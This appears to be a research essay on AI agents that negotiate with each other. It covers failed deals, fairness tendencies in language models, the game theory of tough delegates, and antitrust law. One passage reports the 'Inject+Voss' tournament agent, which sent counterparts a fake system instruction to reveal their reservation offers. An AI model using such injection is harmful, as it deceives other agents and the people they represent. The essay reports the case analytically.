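Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits may help when agents' goals conflict. Two copies of a model, for instance, might make the same demand at the same moment, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason. The advantage of pairing different models shrank when the agents' goals were compatible, and weaker models then made stronger ones perform worse.

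These results are evidence against the idea that agents inherently find it harder to reach deals with another developer's model. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if developers deliberately trained their agents to follow different division principles, because the agents in these tests ran on ordinary commercial models and had instructions written by the same researchers.

### Why the deals failed

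Yao and colleagues ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents saw the full details of each other's projects, which is close to the full-disclosure test for a conflict of norms. Orders exceeded supply in 8.1 per cent of rounds, compared with 12.3 per cent without full disclosure. Misunderstandings about the other agent's situation fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent of rounds. Private information therefore explained about a third of this pair's failures.

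But agents often agreed on a plan and then didn't carry it out, so the failures that remained don't look like conflicts over fairness. A language model used as a judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7 per cent of all rounds where orders exceeded supply. Sometimes the agent that had proposed the split ignored its own proposal and worked out a new plan. At other times it noticed a more rewarding option after its counterpart had accepted. Giving both agents the facts barely changed how often they abandoned agreements. The judge's labels matched human ones only moderately well, so the percentages are approximate.

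Other negotiations repeat themselves or stall. Agents with full information repeated the same allocation after 46.7 per cent of disappointing but successful rounds, compared with 23.1 per cent when they had less information. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, a pair built on the same small model mostly ran out of turns. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, and turning on the models' reasoning mode made no difference. When given a ledger, GPT-4.1 agents reached a deal in 9 to 13 of every 15 runs and GPT-5.2 agents in 5 to 13. The ledger produced many more deals without changing the agents' idea of fairness, which suggests that fairness wasn't the main obstacle.

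In all 330 failed negotiations in the traffic simulation, at least one agent escalated, raising its claim in response to pressure or dismissal. This happened in only 2.7 per cent of the successful ones. Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that escalation caused the failures. A negotiation fails only if claims stay too high, so some of the connection between escalation and failure is built in.

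Instructions can also make a deal nearly impossible. Oh and colleagues tested a method that raises a buyer's offers from 50 to 100 per cent of its budget on a fixed schedule. When six recent models bargained with a DeepSeek seller over single products, they closed an average of 96.4 per cent of deals if they chose their own offers and 36.2 per cent if they followed the schedule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 89.6 to 4.9 per cent. The seller often walked away before the offers became acceptable. The sales agents in Nakatsu and Wang's experiment also got stuck, because their rules forbade the step that their counterpart insisted on.

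Clear cases of incompatible norms are hard to find. The traffic simulation comes closest, since some of its agents had instructions to consider both groups' needs and others to get as much road as possible. Agents generally agreed more often when at least one was fairness-oriented than when both were aggressive. But getting as much as possible isn't a principle of fairness, so a clash between aggressive agents isn't a normative disagreement. The agents also agreed less often when the two groups had equal numbers of vehicles, although impartial principles should be least likely to conflict there, since half the road each would seem the obvious answer.

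*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gives language-model agents opposing ethical frameworks taken from philosophical texts, and a task in which no allocation can satisfy every framework. It studies the fairness that emerges as the agents deliberate, not how often conflicting principles prevent a deal. Measuring that would require giving one agent the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula and another the egalitarian one, disclosing all the facts to both, and counting the deadlocks.

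| Cause of failure | Would a shared division principle help? | Would a fallback procedure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible norms | Yes, if both agents apply it to the same facts | Yes |
| Private information | Only if the agents also find a way to share or check facts | Yes, but an agent may still lie to improve its position |
| Abandoned agreements | No, because the agents had already agreed | Yes, if it enforces the recorded agreement |
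| Loops and stalled talks | Sometimes, by giving both agents the same target | Yes, once a deadline or detector triggers it |
| Rigid or contradictory instructions | No, because instructions override a default | Only if the instructions permit it and neither side has left |

A shared division principle would therefore fix only a small part of what goes wrong in these experiments. A fallback covers more of the causes because it applies whatever the reason agents failed to agree. But it could also encourage agents to claim more. In the traffic simulation, agents failed to agree in almost a third of negotiations even though a fallback was in place. Zhou and colleagues ran no version without one, so nobody can tell whether the fallback made the agents more stubborn.

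Simpler changes may prevent more failed deals than either proposal. In the two-goods test, Albayaydh and Zhao eliminated failed deals just by requiring a fixed format for offers and acceptances. Developers could agree on a message format without taking any position on fairness.

### Whether models already share a sense of fairness

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may have picked up similar ideas about fair division. If so, developers might already share a default without having agreed on one.

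*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In one, two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands exceed the total. When models played each other, their average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 per cent. Two agents that each demanded 51 per cent would narrowly miss a deal, but most pairs would agree and leave some of the sum unclaimed. These are averages, so individual demands can still add up to more than the total. Results also differed somewhat by developer. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

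*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models mostly chose efficient allocations, even when the payoffs were very unequal. They rarely chose the allocation that equalised payoffs, which human participants were more willing to choose. Many of the models' choices were envy-free, meaning nobody would rather have someone else's share. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) also found a strong preference for envy-freeness, and most models judged envy-free allocations fair more often than people did.

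A shared preference for envy-free splits would settle the computing-time example, because the only envy-free split that uses every hour gives A and B 50 hours each. This is also the Nash split. But envy-freeness often leaves several options open. In the two-goods test, each agent could take all of the good it prefers, or they could split both goods equally. Neither agent would envy the other in either case, although the first option creates a third more value.

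Agents that fall back on even splits can miss such gains. The Llama agents that reached a deal in free conversation averaged about 75 per cent of the possible value, the same as an even split of both goods would produce, although individual deals varied widely. Yao and colleagues found that agents asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had a poor result. This habit nearly vanished when both agents could see each other's projects, so it looks more like a shortcut for agents that lack information than a firm belief about fairness.

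Models can also be stricter when they judge a division than when they negotiate one. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek rarely tolerated even a 16:14 split. They punished it far more than an equal split and almost as much as more unfair ones. Two agents that negotiated this way could deadlock over small differences. But the models in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* accepted most offers, and those in the supply-contract experiment nearly always closed the deal. A model's survey answers about fairness and its behavior in punishment games are therefore poor predictors of when it will walk away from a negotiation.

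The models still tend towards an even split when one side is in a stronger position. The supply-contract experiment varied how much each side lost by waiting. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, rational players would have given the buyer about 13 per cent of the gains, but the models gave it 40 per cent. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer should have received 91 per cent but got 71. All nine models moved towards an even split in this way, but from widely different starting points. Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91 per cent on average when it bargained with itself, so an even split is a tendency across many negotiations rather than a rule that each model follows.

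Unequal outside options are a harder test, and there is much less evidence about them. Suppose A could get something worth 60 hours elsewhere. If B insisted on an equal split, A would refuse the 50 hours and there would be no deal, even though the Nash split of 80 hours for A and 20 for B would leave both better off. The supply-contract experiment doesn't cover this case, because both sides always got nothing without a deal. Oh and colleagues included markets with a single seller, where the buyer has fewer alternatives. Deal rates there were 3.3 percentage points lower for single products and 8.8 points lower when several products were on offer. That fits the concern that unequal outside options make deals harder to reach, but the lower rates might also reflect higher prices or tougher sellers.

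Developers also can't count on today's tendencies to last. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models, and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models. Models that cooperated more did not demand less when bargaining, so these figures don't directly measure ideas of fair division, but they show how much a model's social behaviour can change between versions without any announcement. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these experiments.

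## Whether a shared default survives the demand for tougher negotiators

Even if all developers ship agents that follow the same bargaining rule, a company that needs computing time might prefer an agent that holds out for more than the rule allows, and a developer could win its business by offering one. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own to get a better deal. If it does get customers better deals, developers have a reason to abandon any default they have agreed on.

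### Gaining by giving up the freedom to concede

A negotiator who cannot concede leaves the other side to choose between a bad deal and no deal. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having this idea as a graduate student and seeing it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Schelling concluded that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining.

A representative can provide this kind of weakness. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example based on the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. A low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and a high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 5. A responder who negotiates in person will take the low offer, because 1 is better than nothing, and the proposer knows this.

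Now suppose the responder hires a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The delegate would refuse a low offer, leaving the proposer with nothing, so the proposer makes a high one and the delegate never has to refuse. Before the cost of the delegate, the responder's payoff rises from 1 to 5, so hiring one is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.

### Why the other side has to know

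The trick fails if the proposer doesn't know how the delegate earns the fee. The proposer makes the usual low offer, the delegate refuses it, and the responder ends up with nothing. Koçkesen and Ok cite Katz (1991), who showed that a game played by delegates with hidden contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game without delegates.

Koçkesen and Ok then consider a proposer who knows there is a delegate but cannot see the contract. The high offer is the better choice only if the delegate is at least 80 per cent likely to be tough. They argue that the proposer should often believe the delegate is that likely to be tough, since nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts the same offers they would accept themselves.

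That reasoning applies poorly to AI agents. People use agents to save time, so an agent's presence reveals little about its instructions. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the contract can't change once the game starts, but a principal can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds. If B says it has orders never to accept less than 60 hours, A may reasonably suspect that the orders don't exist or won't last.

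Toughness that a developer trains into a model is easier to observe and harder to reverse than toughness chosen by a principal. Outsiders can test the model thousands of times and publish the results, and no customer can retrain it halfway through a negotiation. Strategic delegation therefore looks more promising for developers than for individual principals, at least if agents disclose which model they run on. But outsiders can also test a model with a soft default and learn how much it will concede.

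### When both sides send someone tough

A tough representative is worth less when the other side has one too. In Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model, two firms sell the same product. Each owner decides how to pay a manager, who then decides how much to produce, and each manager knows how the other earns a bonus. Suppose the profit on each unit is 60 minus the total number of units the firms sell.

| What the owners reward | Units produced | Profits |
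|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit alone | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| One also rewards sales | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
| Both also reward sales | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

A manager with a sales bonus produces more, and the rival cuts back to protect the price. An owner therefore gains if only they offer the bonus, but if both owners offer it, each loses 28 per cent of their profit.

Visible contracts can also support cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* adds that owners who can see and revise each other's contracts before the managers start work can settle on any result at least as profitable as the one where both managers are tough, including the highest possible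 joint profit. So the openness that lets a developer advertise a tough agent could also let it advertise one that cooperates with other cooperative agents.

A principal can also bargain harder by misrepresenting what it wants. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this for the Nash principle. Suppose two principals are dividing 100 hours of computing time. A's principal values every hour equally, while B's values each extra hour less, so that h hours are worth √h. The Nash split then gives B 33.3 hours, but B gets 50 if its agent acts as if every hour mattered equally. When the parties are dividing a single good, each does best to act as if it values every unit equally, whatever the other does. If both do this, they split the good equally.

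*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the analysis to several goods and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle. In that setting, one possible result is the division the parties would reach if they had equal budgets and bought what they wanted at market prices.

Unlike the sales bonus, this kind of distortion wastes little or nothing, because the agreed rule always produces a split, even when both agents exaggerate their preferences. This advantage of a common division principle depends on which principle developers choose. Under the egalitarian principle, B could get all 70 hours it can use by claiming that each is worth 0.43 units instead of 0.5. A could reply by understating its own gains, and the rule would not stop the two from continuing until both claimed to value computing time at almost nothing.

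### One default, three possible games

Whether a default survives depends on what happens when agents meet a tough counterpart. Suppose developers X and Y have agreed on a default, and each then ships either the default or a tough agent. Two default agents always share 10 units equally. There are three versions of the game:

- In the deadlock game, default agents give way to tough ones, and two tough agents get nothing.
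- In the compromise game, default agents also give way, but two tough agents eventually settle, after haggling that wastes 3 of the 10 units.
- In the refusal game, default agents refuse to deal with tough ones.

| | Deadlock game | Compromise game | Refusal game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default meets default | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Tough meets default | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Tough meets tough | 0, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 0 |
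| Chance that a developer ships tough agents | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Average payoff to each developer | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5 |

In the deadlock game, if Y ships tough agents with probability q, X earns 5(1 − q) + 3q = 5 − 2q from the default and 7(1 − q) from a tough agent. These are equal when q = 0.4. X does better with a tough agent when q is lower and with the default when q is higher. In the symmetric equilibrium, each developer therefore ships tough agents 40 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of meetings end in deadlock, and each developer earns 4.2. In the two other equilibria, one developer ships tough agents and earns 7, while the other ships the default and earns 3. Both developers therefore have a reason to be the first to turn tough.

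The damage grows quickly with the amount that default agents concede to tough ones. If the concession were 1 unit instead of 2, developers would ship tough agents 20 per cent of the time and 4 per cent of meetings would end in deadlock. If it were 4 units, those figures would be 80 and 64 per cent, and each developer would earn only 1.8 units.

In the compromise game, a tough agent is the better choice whatever the other developer does. It earns 7 instead of 5 against the default, and 3.5 instead of 3 against another tough agent. Both developers therefore ship tough agents and earn 3.5, although each would earn 5 if both shipped the default. Two tough agents earn more here than in the deadlock game, but the developers end up worse off because the risk of deadlock no longer deters them from shipping tough agents.

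This is a problem for some fallback procedures, such as one that gives two tough agents in the deadlock game something instead of nothing.

| What the fallback pays each tough agent | Chance that a developer ships tough agents | Average payoff to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 4.5 |

If developers kept shipping tough agents only 40 per cent of the time, a fallback worth 2 would raise the average payoff from 4.2 to 4.5. But once they adjust that rate, any fallback worth less than 4.2 leaves them worse off than having none. A fallback that wastes almost nothing would still help, and so would DiGiovanni's proposed condition that agents accept a fallback only from counterparts that don't use it to demand more.

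Of the three games, the default holds only in the refusal game, where a developer that switches to tough agents gets 0 instead of 5. Even there, the default has to be in place already. If every developer shipped tough agents, a single developer that returned to the default would still get 0.

Clifton claims that an agreement between developers would enforce itself, but this assumes something like the refusal game. The claim is false in the other two games, where the first developer to break the agreement gains 2 units per meeting.

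Real agents can also be tough to different degrees. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models a negotiation in which each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. The only equilibrium is an equal split, though a more risk-averse side gets less. Yet if each side's share is proportional to its toughness, and the risk of breakdown is proportional to their combined toughness, both sides keep getting tougher until half of all negotiations fail.

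Dutta is more optimistic in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. In Dutta's model, negotiators commit themselves by attaching a penalty to backing down. Those who know each other well still agree at once, and when the penalties are very large, they divide the gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian principle is the case where that ratio is one to one. Companies whose agents deal with each other every day might fit this model better than strangers in a marketplace.

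### Whether tough instructions pay

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of tough AI negotiators so far, a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents haggled over the price of a table or a chair, and negotiated rental and employment contracts with several issues to trade off. In all, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

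Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing its own side's needs). The researchers treated these as separate qualities, so an agent could be both warm and dominant.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
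| Points earned in contract talks that ended in a deal | Fewer | More |
| Value claimed in price haggling, counting failed talks as zero | More | More |

Warm agents did well mainly by avoiding failed negotiations, not by getting better terms. Dominant agents got better terms but lost more deals. In price haggling, the better terms more than made up for the lost deals, but in contract talks, dominance made no significant difference to total points once failed talks were included.

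So a moderately tough agent could profit from haggling with the others, much as in the deadlock game, but extreme toughness backfired. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away. They did this without any agreement between developers, which is some evidence that a default agent would refuse a sufficiently aggressive counterpart. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" did much better with instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

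That agent was tough without seeming so, which is a problem for anyone who hopes default agents will refuse to deal with tough ones. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, with a promise that it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left, so counterparts seem to have disliked the experience even though many had already made a deal.

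Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, where an agent has no reputation to lose. They also didn't assign warmth and dominance at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. And agents that failed to agree on the chair could buy or sell one elsewhere, so they lost little by walking away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other treats it badly. If A has nowhere else to get computing time, it is more likely to give way to a tough B than to walk out.

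In Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude models traded employees' belongings, tough instructions had little effect. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted theirs to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to find a buyer.

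The two results may differ because competitors in the tournament spent days testing their instructions, while the employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. A casual request to "negotiate hard" may not make an agent much tougher. Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect, since its study had only 69 participants.

A principal may have more success by limiting what the agent can spend. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave AI buyers different budgets for the same products and told them all to get the lowest possible price. Buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the first offer they could afford. Those with smaller budgets bargained harder, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. A principal could therefore get a tougher agent just by understating its budget,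 which is a very easy way to apply Schelling's idea, but the agent might then turn down a deal the principal would gladly have paid for. Any developer's customers can do this without changing the default, and a counterpart can't easily tell a false limit from a real one.

### Demanding agents and obliging ones

Today's language models seem to concede fairly easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with two language models and a program built to estimate what other players wanted. Participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Each player had three turns to propose a trade.

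The people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. The program asked for more than it offered, and the others often refused. Its groups still captured 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gains, depending on the number of chip colours. Groups of people and groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 54 to 69 per cent, and groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 per cent.

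This is weaker evidence than it first appears that demanding agents do well even among themselves, which would resemble the compromise game or something better. The program was demanding only when it made proposals. It accepted any proposal from another player that left it better off, so two copies could not get stuck for long. A refusal also did little harm, since another player would soon propose something else. In addition, the program was much better at working out which trades were worthwhile.

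Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment could not measure how much a demanding program would take from an obliging language model. The researchers expect that more aggressive counterparts could exploit such models, and that people who learn how readily AI agents concede may start to demand more of them. That would push a market with a soft default towards the deadlock game.

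### The advantage of a stronger model

A more capable agent may get a customer better deals than a tougher one would. Project Deal tested this by running the same market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Those are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

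Opus got both more deals and better prices, while the dominant agents in the tournament had to give up one for the other, so its advantage looks more like skill than stubbornness. A shared division principle might remove some of that advantage, because skill at haggling matters less when a rule fixes the split. The better agent could still find more trades or argue more persuasively about the facts.

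Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps with older models from several developers. They had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and property, with each playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself. To compare strong and weak agents, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong one.

| Pairing | Result compared with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides |
|---|---|
| Strong buyer, GPT-3.5 as seller | Price 14.1% lower |
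| Strong buyer, Qwen2.5-7B as seller | Price 7.6% lower |
| Strong buyer, Qwen2.5-14B as seller | Price 6.9% lower |
| Weak buyer, strong seller | Price 1.1 to 2.1% higher |

The comparison covers only 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal, so it leaves out the sales that a strong agent lost by asking for too much. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per completed deal, but it completed so few that its total profit suffered. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 balanced margin with number of deals and earned the highest total profits, 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. A developer that wanted to sell the most profitable agent would have had good reason not to make it as tough as possible.

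Models also differ in which side they favour. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers received 32.4 per cent of the gains on average when OpenAI's models bargained with themselves, 51.0 per cent with Google's and 70.2 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. When the researchers removed the cost of delay, OpenAI's figure rose to 40.2 per cent, and the other two moved by less than three percentage points. These differences probably reflect training rather than anyone's strategy. But a seller who learned of them could pick a model that favours sellers, and a buyer could pick a different one. Customers could then undermine a shared default through their choice of model, even if no developer set out to sell a tough agent.

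### Who would notice, and who would ask

Customers won't demand a tougher agent if they don't know theirs is losing. In Project Deal, participants' fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had used, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run, a difference that chance could easily explain.

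Ordinary shoppers would find it just as hard to tell how well their agent had bargained. A buyer who pays 2 per cent too much for a $30,000 car loses $600, but never sees the price a better agent would have reached. A company that buys thousands of parts a month can try two agents on similar orders and compare the bills. The demand for tougher agents will therefore probably come from large companies, while many of the losses would fall on consumers and small firms that don't complain because they don't know they overpaid.

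Large developers have a reason to resist this demand, because their agents often meet each other. Suppose a developer supplies a share s of all agents and wants its customers to do well on average, agents meet at random, and every other developer ships the default. If the developer switches all its agents to tough ones, its customers get an average of 7(1 − s) in the deadlock game, which is more than the 5 they get with the default only if s is below 29 per cent. In the compromise game, the switch benefits them up to a share of 57 per cent. A small specialist that sells only to corporate buyers has much more to gain from tough agents, since its agents rarely meet each other.

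An individual customer of any developer is in the same position as the specialist. Its agent makes up almost none of the market, so in the deadlock game the customer gains from a tough agent as long as fewer than 40 per cent of other agents are tough. A large developer might therefore keep its default while its customers steadily override it.

### How firm a default has to be

Developers could respond by making the default refuse some of the offers it gets from tough agents. If a default agent accepts a tough agent's offer of 3 units only 70 per cent of the time, the tough agent earns 4.9 on average, slightly less than the 5 it would get by following the default. The default agent still averages 2.1, compared with nothing if it always refused. Tough agents do worse than they would by following the default whenever default agents refuse more than two times in seven.

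Mistakes make this harder. If default agents wrongly refused each other in 10 per cent of meetings, the default would earn only 4.5, and they would have to refuse tough agents at least 36 per cent of the time. Default agents would also have to recognise tough agents, and the tournament's polite but acquisitive therapist shows how difficult that could be.

Refusals also harm the principal whose agent refuses. If B demands most of the computing time, A's principal may have work due on Friday and prefer a poor deal to a 30 per cent chance of none. That principal could tell A to accept whatever it can get, and leave other people's agents to discourage B. If the remaining default agents always refuse, up to five in seven principals could tell theirs to give way before tough bargaining becomes the better strategy. But each principal would rather be among those whose agents give way, so a developer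 that lets customers switch off refusals may find that too few leave them on.

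## Whether competition law allows such an agreement

Developers could keep enough refusals in place by agreeing not to let customers switch them off. But developers are competitors, and a customer who wanted a different kind of agent would have nowhere to buy one. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements like this.

A shared default raises two legal questions. Developers who promise each other to build agents in a certain way stop competing on that feature, so the promise itself may be illegal. The default may also raise prices in the markets where the agents work, if competing sellers of steel or hotel rooms all use agents that follow the same rule. This could happen even if the agreement did little harm to competition between developers.

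### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests, which Felstead (2026) describes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that lose a private suit usually pay three times the damage they caused, and the Justice Department can prosecute price-fixing as a crime.

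Developers would want the rule of reason to apply, but even then a court would accept only some kinds of benefit. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, so nobody can justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

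Part of the case for a common division principle looks very similar, because a developer who argues that competition to sell tough agents will cause dangerous deadlocks is arguing that competition is harmful. An appeal to fairness would not work any better. In *United States v. Trenton Potteries* (1927), the Court held that makers of bathroom fixtures could not defend fixed prices by showing that the prices were reasonable. By the same logic, developers who had agreed to impose the Nash split on prices could not defend the agreement by proving that the split is impartial.

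Developers could make a better argument that a shared rule lets agents trade when they would otherwise deadlock, and courts count extra trade as a benefit. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a licence covering the work of thousands of composers at a single price was not automatically illegal, partly because no composer could have offered such a licence alone. Developers could similarly argue that agents able to bargain with anyone's agents are a new product. But they would need evidence, and the experiments so far provide little, because agents from different developers mostly reach deals already. A court might also ask why developers couldn't fix the problem with something less restrictive, such as a message format.

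Under the *Professional Engineers* opinion, ethical norms that promote competition may be lawful. Buyers can compare offers more easily if they can trust what sellers' agents tell them, so an agreement that agents will not lie about facts seems much safer than an agreement about who gets what.

### When competing sellers follow one rule

A buyer and a seller who agree to split their gains equally are setting the terms of their own deal, and the buyer can still go elsewhere. But going elsewhere helps the buyer much less if all the sellers have adopted the same rule.

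Suppose two sellers can each make a product for 40, and a buyer who needs one values it at 100. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the other until the price is close to 40. Now suppose both sellers use agents that split the gains from a sale equally with the buyer and ignore rival offers. The gains are 60, so both agents ask for 70, and the buyer pays about 30 more than under competition.

The outcome changes if the agents count a rival's offer as part of the buyer's disagreement point. When the first seller asks for 70, the buyer can gain 30 by accepting. The second seller's agent divides only the remaining 30 equally and asks for 55. The first seller's agent responds by asking for 47.5, and the price keeps falling towards 40. So a shared division principle need not raise prices, but developers would have to specify how agents treat rival offers.

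A common rule can do harm even if sellers charge different prices. If two sellers had costs of 40 and 60, agents that ignored rival offers would ask for 70 and 80, while under ordinary competition the buyer would pay about 60. A common rule among buyers can do similar harm. If every employer's agent used a formula that ignored other job offers, wages would probably fall.

There is some evidence that pricing software can weaken competition when rivals all use it. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations and found that, where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Section 1 doesn't cover sellers who reach high prices this way, because it requires an agreement.

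The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data, which the software used to recommend rents. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old.

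In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, a federal appeals court found no violation where Las Vegas hotels had each licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. Competing sellers can therefore probably use the same bargaining agent if each chooses it independently. The developer takes a much larger risk if its agent uses one seller's private terms when it bargains for a rival.

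California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price or term it recommends. An agent that applied a formula only to its own seller's costs and the buyer's needs might fall outside this definition, but one that considered rival offers might fall within it, even though considering those offers lowered the price to 40 in the example. Using or distributing that agent would still be illegal only if there were also an unlawful agreement or coercion, so developers have good reason to let sellers override the default freely.

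AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's main antitrust statute. Plaintiffs need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out that each company acted alone. Several of the largest developers are based in California, so this could matter even if federal enforcers would tolerate the agreement.

American enforcers have given little guidance on agents that bargain. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, asked the public which new technologies needed guidance and gave algorithmic pricing as an example. The European Commission has been clearer about responsibility. Under its 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee, so it can't escape liability by blaming the software.

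### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Price-fixing restricts competition by object, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect on competition. Companies can defend an agreement if they show that it improves products or promotes progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. Price-fixing almost never passes this test.

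European courts have been somewhat more willing than American ones to consider public aims. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But in December 2023 the Court ruled that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally falls outside Article 101 if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If three large developers drew up a bargaining standard in private and promised each other to follow it, the standard would fail at least the first three conditions. A voluntary standard would be legally safer, but developers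 could abandon it wherever tough agents get better deals.

The guidelines treat standard terms of sale, their closest match to a fallback procedure, in a similar way. Terms that companies are free to ignore usually raise no competition concerns unless they influence prices.

In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had also standardised the filler neck for the cleaning fluid, and the Commission told them that this raised no concern. A shared message format for agents resembles the filler neck, because it makes products compatible, while a promise not to sell better negotiators resembles the agreement on exhaust cleaning.

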